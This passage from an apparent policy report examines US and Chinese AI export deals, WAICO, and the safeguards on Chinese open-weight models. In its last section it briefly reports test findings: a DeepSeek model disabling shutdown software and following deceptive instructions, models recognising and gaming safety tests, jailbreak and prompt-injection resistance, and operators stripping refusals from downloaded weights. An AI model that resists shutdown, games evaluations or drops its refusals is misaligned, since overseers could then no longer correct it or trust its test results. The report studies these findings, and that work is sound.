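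Leber and colleagues take the opposite view. They see no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule and no visible concessions on China or Russia, though Emirati officials reportedly promised that Americans would own most of G42. The overall trend supports the critics. Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE would have faced published security standards and a cap on chips. During 2025 it faced private conditions without the cap, and since July 2026 its approved buyers have needed no licence.

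Rivalry with China only partly explains this. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* describes the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule as a gamble that the gains from competing with Chinese suppliers would outweigh the greater risk of chips reaching adversaries. But the Biden administration had faced the same Chinese suppliers four months earlier and chosen tighter rules. The Chinese offer is unlikely to have improved enough in that time to explain the reversal.

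Biden's officials worried more about China obtaining the chips, while Trump's worried more about losing customers to China. Fear of losing customers makes a government more reluctant to walk away from a sale, even when the buyer's alternatives are poor. Rivalry can therefore produce strict or lax terms, depending on what the supplier's government thinks it is competing for.

There were other motives for the July 2026 change too. BIS justified it mainly by the UAE's help against Iran, including in the American and Israeli strikes that began that February, and by its trade with and investment in the United States. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Stone found that useful governments received similar favours at the IMF. The UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States also gave it some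 leverage over its supplier.

Private interest is another possible motive. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Helberg rejected any suggestion that the purchase had won the UAE its chips, saying the United States wants to export them. No investigation has found improper conduct, according to TNW.

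The United States has also relaxed its approach to chip sales to China itself. In January 2026 BIS revised how it reviews applications to sell certain chips there, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In November the Financial Times reported that the government had approved sales by Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). If Chinese companies can buy some American chips directly, there is less reason to require a data centre in Abu Dhabi to keep them away from similar chips. The diversion rules still have a purpose, because the Gulf's newest chips may be better than any the United States will sell to China.

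There is no known American demand for warrants or limits on face recognition that a Chinese offer could have defeated, so this evidence does not show rivalry destroying a rights norm. The United States had a large technical lead and could have asked for such rules, but it appears to have used its leverage for other things.

### The Gulf companies as suppliers

G42 and Humain now sell computing power as well as buy chips. By November 2025, G42 had infrastructure in Abu Dhabi, France and four American states. In May 2026, Core42 became the main tenant of a data centre in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). Humain says it wants to handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030. In October 2026, it expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's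 *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Microsoft and G42 said in 2024 that they would bring AI and digital services to underserved countries, and they have since worked together in Kenya. They and an Emirati university also founded an organisation to promote responsible AI standards in the Middle East and the Global South.

A ministry that rents computing power from G42 may have to accept terms that the United States first negotiated with Abu Dhabi. Customer screening is the easiest term to pass on because it is designed to apply to customers. A company with Chinese owners could lose access to a service in its own country under a condition its government never discussed. Helberg said that the monitoring planned for G42 might extend across Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, which would apply this condition more widely.

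If the ministry stores its citizens' records in Abu Dhabi, Emirati law may determine who can read them, and the disclosed American conditions barely address this. To protect those records, a ministry with bargaining power could ask to hold the only encryption keys or to have the data stored in its own country.

Gulf companies are also a weaker alternative to American suppliers than their wealth suggests. A government that plays G42 off against Microsoft may get a lower price, but both sellers depend on American chips and therefore on American permission. Gulf investors seem aware of this. Leber and colleagues note that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, and that Saudi Arabia's Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm.

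## The American export packages and China's AI organization

American officials negotiated the Gulf deals one buyer at a time. In 2026 both powers also began making offers to much of the rest of the world at once. The United States assembled a catalogue of complete AI systems for its diplomats to present abroad, and China founded an international organisation that any state can ask to join. The American texts contain detailed rules about who may supply the technology, while the Chinese texts contain more about safety and fairness, mostly in general terms. A government can accept either offer, or both, without promising to limit its police or to test a model before using it.

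### What goes into an American package

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of *full-stack packages*, which bundle hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The order's aims include reducing other countries' reliance on systems from adversaries and promoting American "standards and governance models", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*.

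The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), published in April, mostly sets requirements for the sellers of a package rather than rules about its use. Companies must form a consortium that covers all five parts of the package, with an American company in the lead. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans should normally own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. In exceptional cases a foreign company can take the main role in hardware or models, but only in a package for its own country.

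The firmest rules exclude companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. These companies, and any they control, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. For example, the consortium could not use a Kenyan installation firm with a Chinese majority owner. The department will also reject any package containing a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, even if an American company operates the model. It is more flexible about hardware. Applicants must disclose products from these companies, which suggests some Chinese components could remain.

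The requirements on privacy are much looser. Applicants must describe their privacy measures and say which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones suited to the market, those measures would meet. Officials then consider how well the package fits guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute. One of the NIST documents includes a baseline of privacy controls, which is the closest the call comes to a rights norm. But the department sets no minimum and uses no fixed scoring, so a package with weak privacy measures could presumably still pass. Even good controls of this kind mainly govern how an organisation looks after personal data, and would not require the police to get a warrant before searching it.

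The call requires almost nothing on model safety. A consortium doesn't have to test its models for dangerous abilities, make them refuse certain requests or report incidents. It must identify customers and uses that might raise problems under export law, but it can apply before it knows who its customers are. The suggested applications include law, defence and government administration, and the call sets no separate limits on surveillance.

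Buyers may still get some safeguards by default. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists five American developers that have agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate models before release: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, though it doesn't specify what officials should look for. A ministry that buys an American package may benefit from these checks, but it would have no contractual right to complain if a developer stopped taking part.

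The call also directs American support towards countries where China is competing. Each proposal must identify the foreign competition in its target market, and its case is stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. In the bargaining model, such a buyer has a good outside option and will accept few conditions. The programme therefore favours the buyers on whom the United States would find it hardest to impose a privacy or safety rule. This preference makes sense if the programme's main purpose is to keep Chinese equipment out.

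### The 33 consortia

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) records that companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. That was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The same officials warned that the Commerce and State Departments didn't have enough staff to promote the packages. The government is therefore unlikely to have many people to check how a foreign ministry uses them.

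While officials reviewed the proposals, the administration began calling AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The scheme became the American SI Exports Program, and the office that receives proposals became the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The new name did not change what a package had to contain.

On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one, so there are only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which AI agents run on the software company's cloud, use its own and other companies' models, and rely on its subsidiary Informatica for data governance.

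A selected consortium gets introductions to foreign governments, faster export licence reviews and priority when it seeks federal finance. It is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. The buyer will still negotiate an ordinary contract, which could include privacy or safety terms if the buyer asked for them.

A government could also, in principle, buy the chips, model and applications without the security measures that every package must include, because an individual sale may use only some of the five parts. From 30 November, the department also planned to accept consortia formed for a single deal, which need to supply only the parts required for that deal.

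While applications were still open, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The preference for markets with Chinese competition partly addresses this concern, because American companies might otherwise lose those deals. But the department set no limit on the number of selections and promised to accept every eligible proposal it judged to be in the national interest. Companies therefore didn't have to compete for places by offering better safeguards, although the number of applications suggests that many would have been willing to.

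American officials present the packages as a way for buyers to gain independence. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that countries using American systems could keep sensitive data within their borders. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also announced a new fund at the World Bank, financing from several American agencies, and technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. Many buyers want local storage, so competition should help to spread it, though storing records locally does not keep them from the domestic police.

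### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement

The export programme deals mainly with companies. The United States works with governments through Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals that it launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several of the new partners, including El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan, are more likely to buy AI than to export it.

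At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a broader statement on AI, following an earlier one between the United States and India. The signatories' commitments are soft. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they "support" policies that promote innovation, "plan" to cooperate on supply chains, "seek" to encourage private investment and will "explore" exporting AI systems together.

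In the passage most relevant to safety, the signatories call for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They use "trusted" six times in the statement without defining it. In American telecom policy, the word usually meant that equipment came from somewhere other than China, and it may well mean the same here. The signatories don't mention privacy, surveillance or human rights, though they do list the rule of law among their shared values.

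A signatory government that wanted a law requiring safety tests could cite the phrase "secure and trusted" in this statement, while a company opposed to the tests could cite "pro-growth". The company would have the stronger argument, since the statement's first priority is regulation that favours innovation. But nothing in the statement would stop the government from passing the law.

Pax Silica's practical projects may have more effect than its declarations. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for up to three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. It wants a system that verifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and moves approved shipments through ports faster, starting with a pilot in Panama. Companies would have a commercial reason to use the system, and customs officers could apply it every day. This could make supplier-security checks routine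 without any government threatening anyone. But the system would not control how a ministry uses the chips after they arrive.

### China's action plan and the founding of WAICO

China set out its position at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible "international public good". It calls for better infrastructure and help for developing countries, as well as systems to test and evaluate AI risks, the sharing of information about threats, and stronger standards for personal data. These voluntary proposals address model safety more fully than either the American call for packages or the AI Opportunity statement.

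At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more states soon followed, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 of these 37 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. By November, WAICO had 38 members.

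Magliveras, a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". As part of the second purpose, members are to create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI's development.

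That last phrase has a commercial meaning as well as a moral one. In an environment without discrimination, governments presumably wouldn't exclude a supplier for being Chinese. If so, WAICO supports a norm directly opposed to the supplier-security rules in the American packages. Buyers also gain from that norm, because they can still turn to another supplier.

Article 3 lists WAICO's tasks and limits them to civilian AI. WAICO will match members that need technology with those that can supply it, help members build expertise, and encourage open-source development. It is also meant to align members' governance rules and technical standards, and to work with the United Nations and other organisations. The work on standards could eventually produce a shared model-safety norm, such as a common test that developers run before release. Matching buyers with suppliers is likely to start sooner,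 since Chinese companies already have products to sell.

Members can also expect practical help. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promised AI training and seminars for developing countries, new cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, according to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank. Training can spread norms without formal conditions, because officials take home the rules and habits they learn. Which norms spread will depend on the courses, since the training could cover how to test a medical model or how to monitor social media.

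### What each text requires

The texts differ more in what they prohibit than in what they require of a buyer.

| Text | Supplier security | Rights | Model safety | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for export packages | Excludes consortium members, subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern | Sellers describe privacy measures; no minimum | Cybersecurity considered; no testing of models required | Conditions for sellers that want government support |
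| AI Opportunity statement | "Trusted" supply chains, undefined | Mentions the rule of law | "Secure and trusted" AI, undefined | Statement of intentions |
| China's action plan | No exclusion of suppliers by nationality | Calls for stronger standards for personal data | Calls for risk testing and sharing of threat information | Voluntary |
| WAICO agreement | Favours a "non-discriminatory" environment | Human-centred, "ethical" AI | "Safe, secure" AI; may align technical standards | Treaty, with mainly financial and procedural duties |

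WAICO is the only one of the four that is a treaty between states, but the duties Magliveras describes are limited to paying an annual contribution and giving at least a year's notice before leaving. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership. A government with no data protection law and a history of spying on journalists could join without passing such a law or ending the spying.

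The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China ratified first, in early November, so two more would be enough. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with very few members. Its Council needs two thirds of the members present, and if it fails to reach a consensus it can decide by two thirds of the votes. With three members, two would be a quorum. Magliveras says a single vote could then carry a decision, though the other member present would have to abstain, because one vote is less than two thirds of two. If all 38 ratified, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18 could carry a decision.

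Magliveras thinks the Council might adopt binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. That would give WAICO a power that Pax Silica lacks, and a majority could use it to require model tests. The obstacle is political, because the Council must first try to reach a consensus among governments that joined mainly for access to technology, and any member that dislikes a rule can leave after a year. Magliveras describes no inspectors and no penalties for members that break the rules.

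WAICO's funding could also weaken its safety work. Companies and individuals may contribute if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn income from joint projects. A company that sells AI models could therefore help pay for the body that introduces it to customers and might one day set its safety standards. The Council would have to decide whether that was a conflict of interest.

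On the American side, only export law has much force. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set new limits on chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Critics had wanted such limits in the UAE. The rule also required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except where the recipient is an American company that meets reporting rules. The bureau can refuse a licence, restrict trade with a company that breaks the rules, and consider measures against a country that tolerates evasion. These rules and penalties enforce a supplier-security norm. The United States could attach a rights norm to the same licences, but the bureau says its purpose is to keep computing power from countries it regards as a threat.

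### Whether countries have to choose

Neither organisation is known to forbid its members from joining the other, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft American letter telling signatories to choose a side. The draft shows what officials were considering, but it doesn't establish that the United States sent the letter or would have punished anyone for ignoring it.

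Such a letter would matter more than the AI Opportunity statement. A believable threat would act as the penalty *p* in the bargaining model. A threat to withhold chips would be serious, because China can't yet offer equally good ones in large numbers. But if the only condition were that a country leave WAICO, the United States would use up leverage on that country's diplomatic position instead of on how it treats its citizens.

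The bureau attributes the November chip rule to a higher risk of chips being diverted from the five countries it named. This is a more likely reason than punishment for joining WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are all founding members of WAICO, but Singapore and Thailand were not among SESEC's 37 members, and the bureau did not impose the same requirement on Kenya or South Africa, which were.

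Buyers also have reason to doubt that American supply is reliable. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, says that confusing and rapidly changing American policies, including brief licence requirements for foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China seem the more predictable partner. Even if American officials introduced such controls for security reasons, an interruption would harm a hospital that depends on the model, and that risk makes the American offer less attractive. A government that fears being cut off will be reluctant to accept any condition that leaves it dependent on a single supplier.

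### What both powers have agreed to

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China both supported the New Delhi declaration from the India AI Impact Summit, although Kratsios called on countries there to reject global governance of AI. The United States was evidently willing to support a general text as long as no international body could tell it what to do. A buyer can't rely on such a text to get better terms from either supplier.

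The United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 members. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised the use of AI, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Magliveras argues that the UN's current efforts cannot produce binding rules. Those efforts may also end soon, since the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

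The consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, produced some of the best evidence on what buyers want. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. That fits the argument that a country's leaders and its citizens may value a safety rule differently. It also helps explain the appeal of WAICO, which mainly offers training and access to technology. If governments don't ask for safety rules, competition between suppliers gives neither power much reason to include them.

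The ranking doesn't show that governments are indifferent to safety, because a ministry with no engineers can't test a model and may see skills as a first step towards safety. The UN's scientific panel, which presented its first report in Geneva, estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Governments elsewhere might reasonably want more capacity before they spend much time on rules for it.

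The United States and China have gone a little further in direct talks. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

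Williams's model would predict some agreement on the subjects of the talks, because neither power gains from an accident that starts a war. The incident channel is also a modest model-safety norm, if the two governments use it, but it would not by itself warn a third country about a fault in a model that country runs. Unlike the nuclear suppliers in 1975, the two powers have not agreed on common export conditions.

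Some technical cooperation may be easier. At a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The American standards institute has a project on standards for secure AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Both governments support work on testing, but neither has made the results a condition of the exports it promotes. Like the telecom industry's certificates, a shared test would be most useful to countries that buy from both sides and can't afford a laboratory.

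### The dispute over WAICO

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, makes the main human rights objection to WAICO. He argues that China wants to make its approach to AI seem normal, including the idea that each state may control information within its borders without interference. WAICO can do this without passing any rules, because it will bring officials together, train them and develop technical standards. Members may then promote the same ideas in more influential organisations, such as UN bodies.

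China's defenders reply that the existing system leaves most countries out. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that existing arrangements are fragmented. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, saying that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was defending broad participation in general, and his presence doesn't mean the UN approves of everything WAICO might do.

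This is a fair answer to the charge that China should not have founded a new organisation, but it doesn't address Caster's concern. A government can use its say in AI governance to defend surveillance of its own citizens. Several WAICO members have benefited from that kind of sovereignty, including Myanmar's military government, which bought one of Geedge's internet filters.

Caster's objection applies to the American offer too, though less strongly. Kratsios also promised buyers "sovereignty", by which he meant owning and using the best technology for their people's benefit. The American packages leave decisions about police access to the buyer's own laws. American officials also say the packages will spread American values. William Kimmitt, head of the International Trade Administration, spoke of infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values" in the U.S. Department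 of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The call he signed has rules for the technology and some guidance on standards, but doesn't specify which values a package must reflect.

Blablová doubts that WAICO will shape governance much through its documents. She sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, win support at the UN, and open markets for Chinese AI. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt standards led by China. Both assessments date from the organisation's first weeks, before it had a working Council.

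If Blablová is right, safety norms will reach WAICO's members through the models they install. She notes that in some studies, leading Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous answers than comparable Western ones. She also notes that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing. China would have to want that, because its companies make most of the models. In the meantime, the safeguards that people in member states get will depend on what Chinese developers build into their models and whether local users leave those safeguards in place.

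## Chinese open-weight models and the safeguards that travel with them

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese companies let anyone download the weights (trained parameters) of many of their models, including leading ones, for free. WAICO is meant to encourage open-source development, but such releases were common before it existed. With a free download, the developer has no sale to which it could attach a safety condition and no later order it could delay if the user misbehaved.

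In 2026 tests, leading Chinese open-weight models resisted misuse less well than American models that people use through their developers' own services. Part of that difference probably comes from open release rather than Chinese origin, because an operator can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded American model.

### Who can stop a user

When a company hosts its own model, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude, every request passes through computers it controls. The company can run separate software, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It can also keep records, close a customer's account and fix a fault for all users at once.

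The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its tendency to refuse certain requests, which the developer trained into the weights. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this a "model-level" safeguard, as distinct from the "system-level" safeguards that a host adds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its refusals, for example by altering the weights. The developer would probably not find out and could not take the model back. A corrected version would help only the users who chose to download it.

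American policy relies heavily on developers to keep their models safe. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign of how limited that approach is.

Companies other than the developer can host an open-weight model. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. These hosts can choose to add classifiers and close accounts. The same Chinese model may therefore have strong safeguards on one company's servers and none on a private machine.

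A free model gives every buyer an alternative, so an American company has less room to impose conditions, even in countries where no other supplier is interested. But the Chinese developer also gets little leverage, because the buyer already has a copy of the model.

Developers can still set conditions in a licence. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms. A licence could also forbid dangerous uses, but the developer would have to discover a breach and enforce the licence, perhaps in a country whose government was the one breaking it.

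### Why a Ugandan developer used Qwen and then Gemma

Developers have shared more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for exchanging AI models. Google's models come second, with 83,000. Munga (2026) cites these figures in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* and writes that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models.

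The counts are global, so they don't show how many versions came from Africa or Asia. They also measure what developers upload, not what people use. Thousands of uploaded experiments could have fewer users than one popular service. A joint congressional report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the United States, but that much of this use was hard to track. Tracking is unlikely to be easier in countries where fewer officials monitor such use.

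Developers may choose between Chinese and American models for reasons unrelated to the country of origin. Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model, on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. According to Munga, the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They can work on a phone, and developers can train them for speech as well as text, which is useful where many people can't read well.

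Cost matters too. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese models were up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on a platform that sells access to both, according to a translation by the Chinese site Huxiu. The typical gap is smaller. A low price per request also saves less if a model needs more attempts to finish a task. In 2025, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance. Those models are now out of date, but buyers still need to compare the cost per completed task.

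Downloading a model also lets developers adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. *An Open Door*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that large language models are expensive to build but relatively cheap to adapt. It adds that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, so a model that runs on a local device can reach people whom a hosted service can't. Developers with their own copy also avoid depending on a single foreign vendor.

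The House committee instead calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares this with Huawei's expansion, which American politicians tried to reverse only after small telecom companies had installed the equipment. The committee wants the United States to build its own alternative, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But it agrees with Munga that cost, customisation and good performance are driving adoption.

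The comparison with Huawei is weak in one respect, because switching models looks much easier than replacing a mobile network. Replacing a network means replacing base stations, while Sunbird AI could start its next project on an American model and presumably reuse the language data it had collected. A developer can still come to depend on a supplier's improvements. But if switching is easier, China gets less lasting influence from a popular model than from a network, and American companies could win these users back with a better product.

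### How well the models resist misuse

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the most detailed public picture of a leading Chinese model's safeguards. The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks that CAISI sent it, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But when they gave it ten tasks that involved building working attack software step by step, it never refused.

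GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. It resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model is reading. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the American models, but later than on other open-weight models.

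These comparisons depend on how CAISI ran the models. It used the American models, versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, through their developers' services, with the public safeguards switched on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it notes that Z.ai's hosted version might have given different results. The results can therefore help a ministry choose between an American service and a Chinese download, but they are a poor guide to which company trains its models more carefully, and they don't show how an American download such as Gemma would have done.

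Later tests also found weak safeguards in more capable models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the scores overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company.

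By August the gap in ability had narrowed. CAISI placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it was concerned about the model's hacking skills, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. An AI governance researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

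Competition has not prevented Z.ai, a Chinese developer, from adopting a version of the American practice of testing before release. But Z.ai delayed only two weeks before publishing the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, which sells a competing product, judged GLM-5.3's safeguards inadequate. Anthropic had given its own comparable model only to selected defenders.

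CAISI also has an interest, because it belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports. Its findings on GLM-5.2 were mixed, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but governments choosing between suppliers would still have reason to want a second opinion. Some criticism now comes from inside China. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

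Chinese developers publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the models had results published by the day of release. The companies may have tested more models privately, but a developer in Kampala can't use unpublished results. The share for major models could also be higher if many of the 857 were minor variants.

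Chinese institutes have tested models too. CAICT, a government research institute, graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and put nine of them in its medium-risk category. But the institute anonymises most of the results it reports, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Naming the models would take the institute almost no effort and would let foreign users choose the safer ones.

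All these tests may overstate how safely the models behave in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have become nearly as good as American ones at recognising when they are being tested. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro described the scenario as probably fictional.

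### Political censorship and China's domestic rules

Political censorship is a separate problem from misuse, because a model could refuse to discuss protests in Beijing and still help someone break into a computer. CAISI found censorship in DeepSeek's models in 2025, but more recent evidence is more mixed.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. The questions came in several languages and with different descriptions of the person asking. Some Chinese models criticised the government. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described extensive documentation of violations.

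Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the government positively by the standards of a Western liberal democracy. The scores therefore depend partly on a political judgement that a user in Jakarta might not share. This may not matter for a service that gives advice on crops. A school that uses a model to teach history has more reason to worry, because pupils could absorb an official Chinese account without knowing its source.

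Chinese law gives developers a reason to censor their models, because companies in China must follow content safety rules, some of which concern politics. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI applied to services for the public in mainland China and exempted developers that offered no such service. As worded, the measures did not require a company to censor a model it released only to foreigners.

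The rules could still affect foreign users, because a company that serves customers in China may prefer to train one model that complies with Chinese rules and publish the same weights abroad, much as the Brussels effect spreads European safeguards. Ozerov's mixed results suggest that this happens unevenly. Some companies may do part of their filtering in the services they host in China, and people who download the weights would not get those filters.

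Local developers can retrain a model to answer questions it used to refuse. That would be an improvement if the refusals were political, but an operator can remove safeguards against misuse in much the same way.

### What local control makes possible

Supporters of open models see local control as a safety benefit. A hospital that runs a model in its own building does not have to send patients' questions to a foreign company, though it still relies on the country's data protection law to stop the domestic police from reading them.

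At a 2024 CSIS discussion, supporters also argued that a wider range of developers test open models and can find faults that the original company missed. That is plausible for a popular model, but open weights don't usually come with the training data, so outsiders can observe how the model behaves without knowing why. Munga distinguishes such models from fully open-source ones like the American institute Ai2's OLMo, which comes with its source code and information about its training data.

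Developers can also adapt the safeguards. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in Luganda, and a Ugandan team is better placed to notice and correct this than a company in Hangzhou or California. However, retraining a model on new material can accidentally weaken its existing refusals, so the team would have to test it again, which small organisations may lack the money or skills to do.

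Critics worry that criminals will use open models for deepfakes and cyberattacks. Supporters told CSIS that the worst offenders would get around the restrictions on closed models anyway. That argument may hold for a foreign intelligence service, but it is less convincing for an ordinary criminal who would give up after a few refusals.

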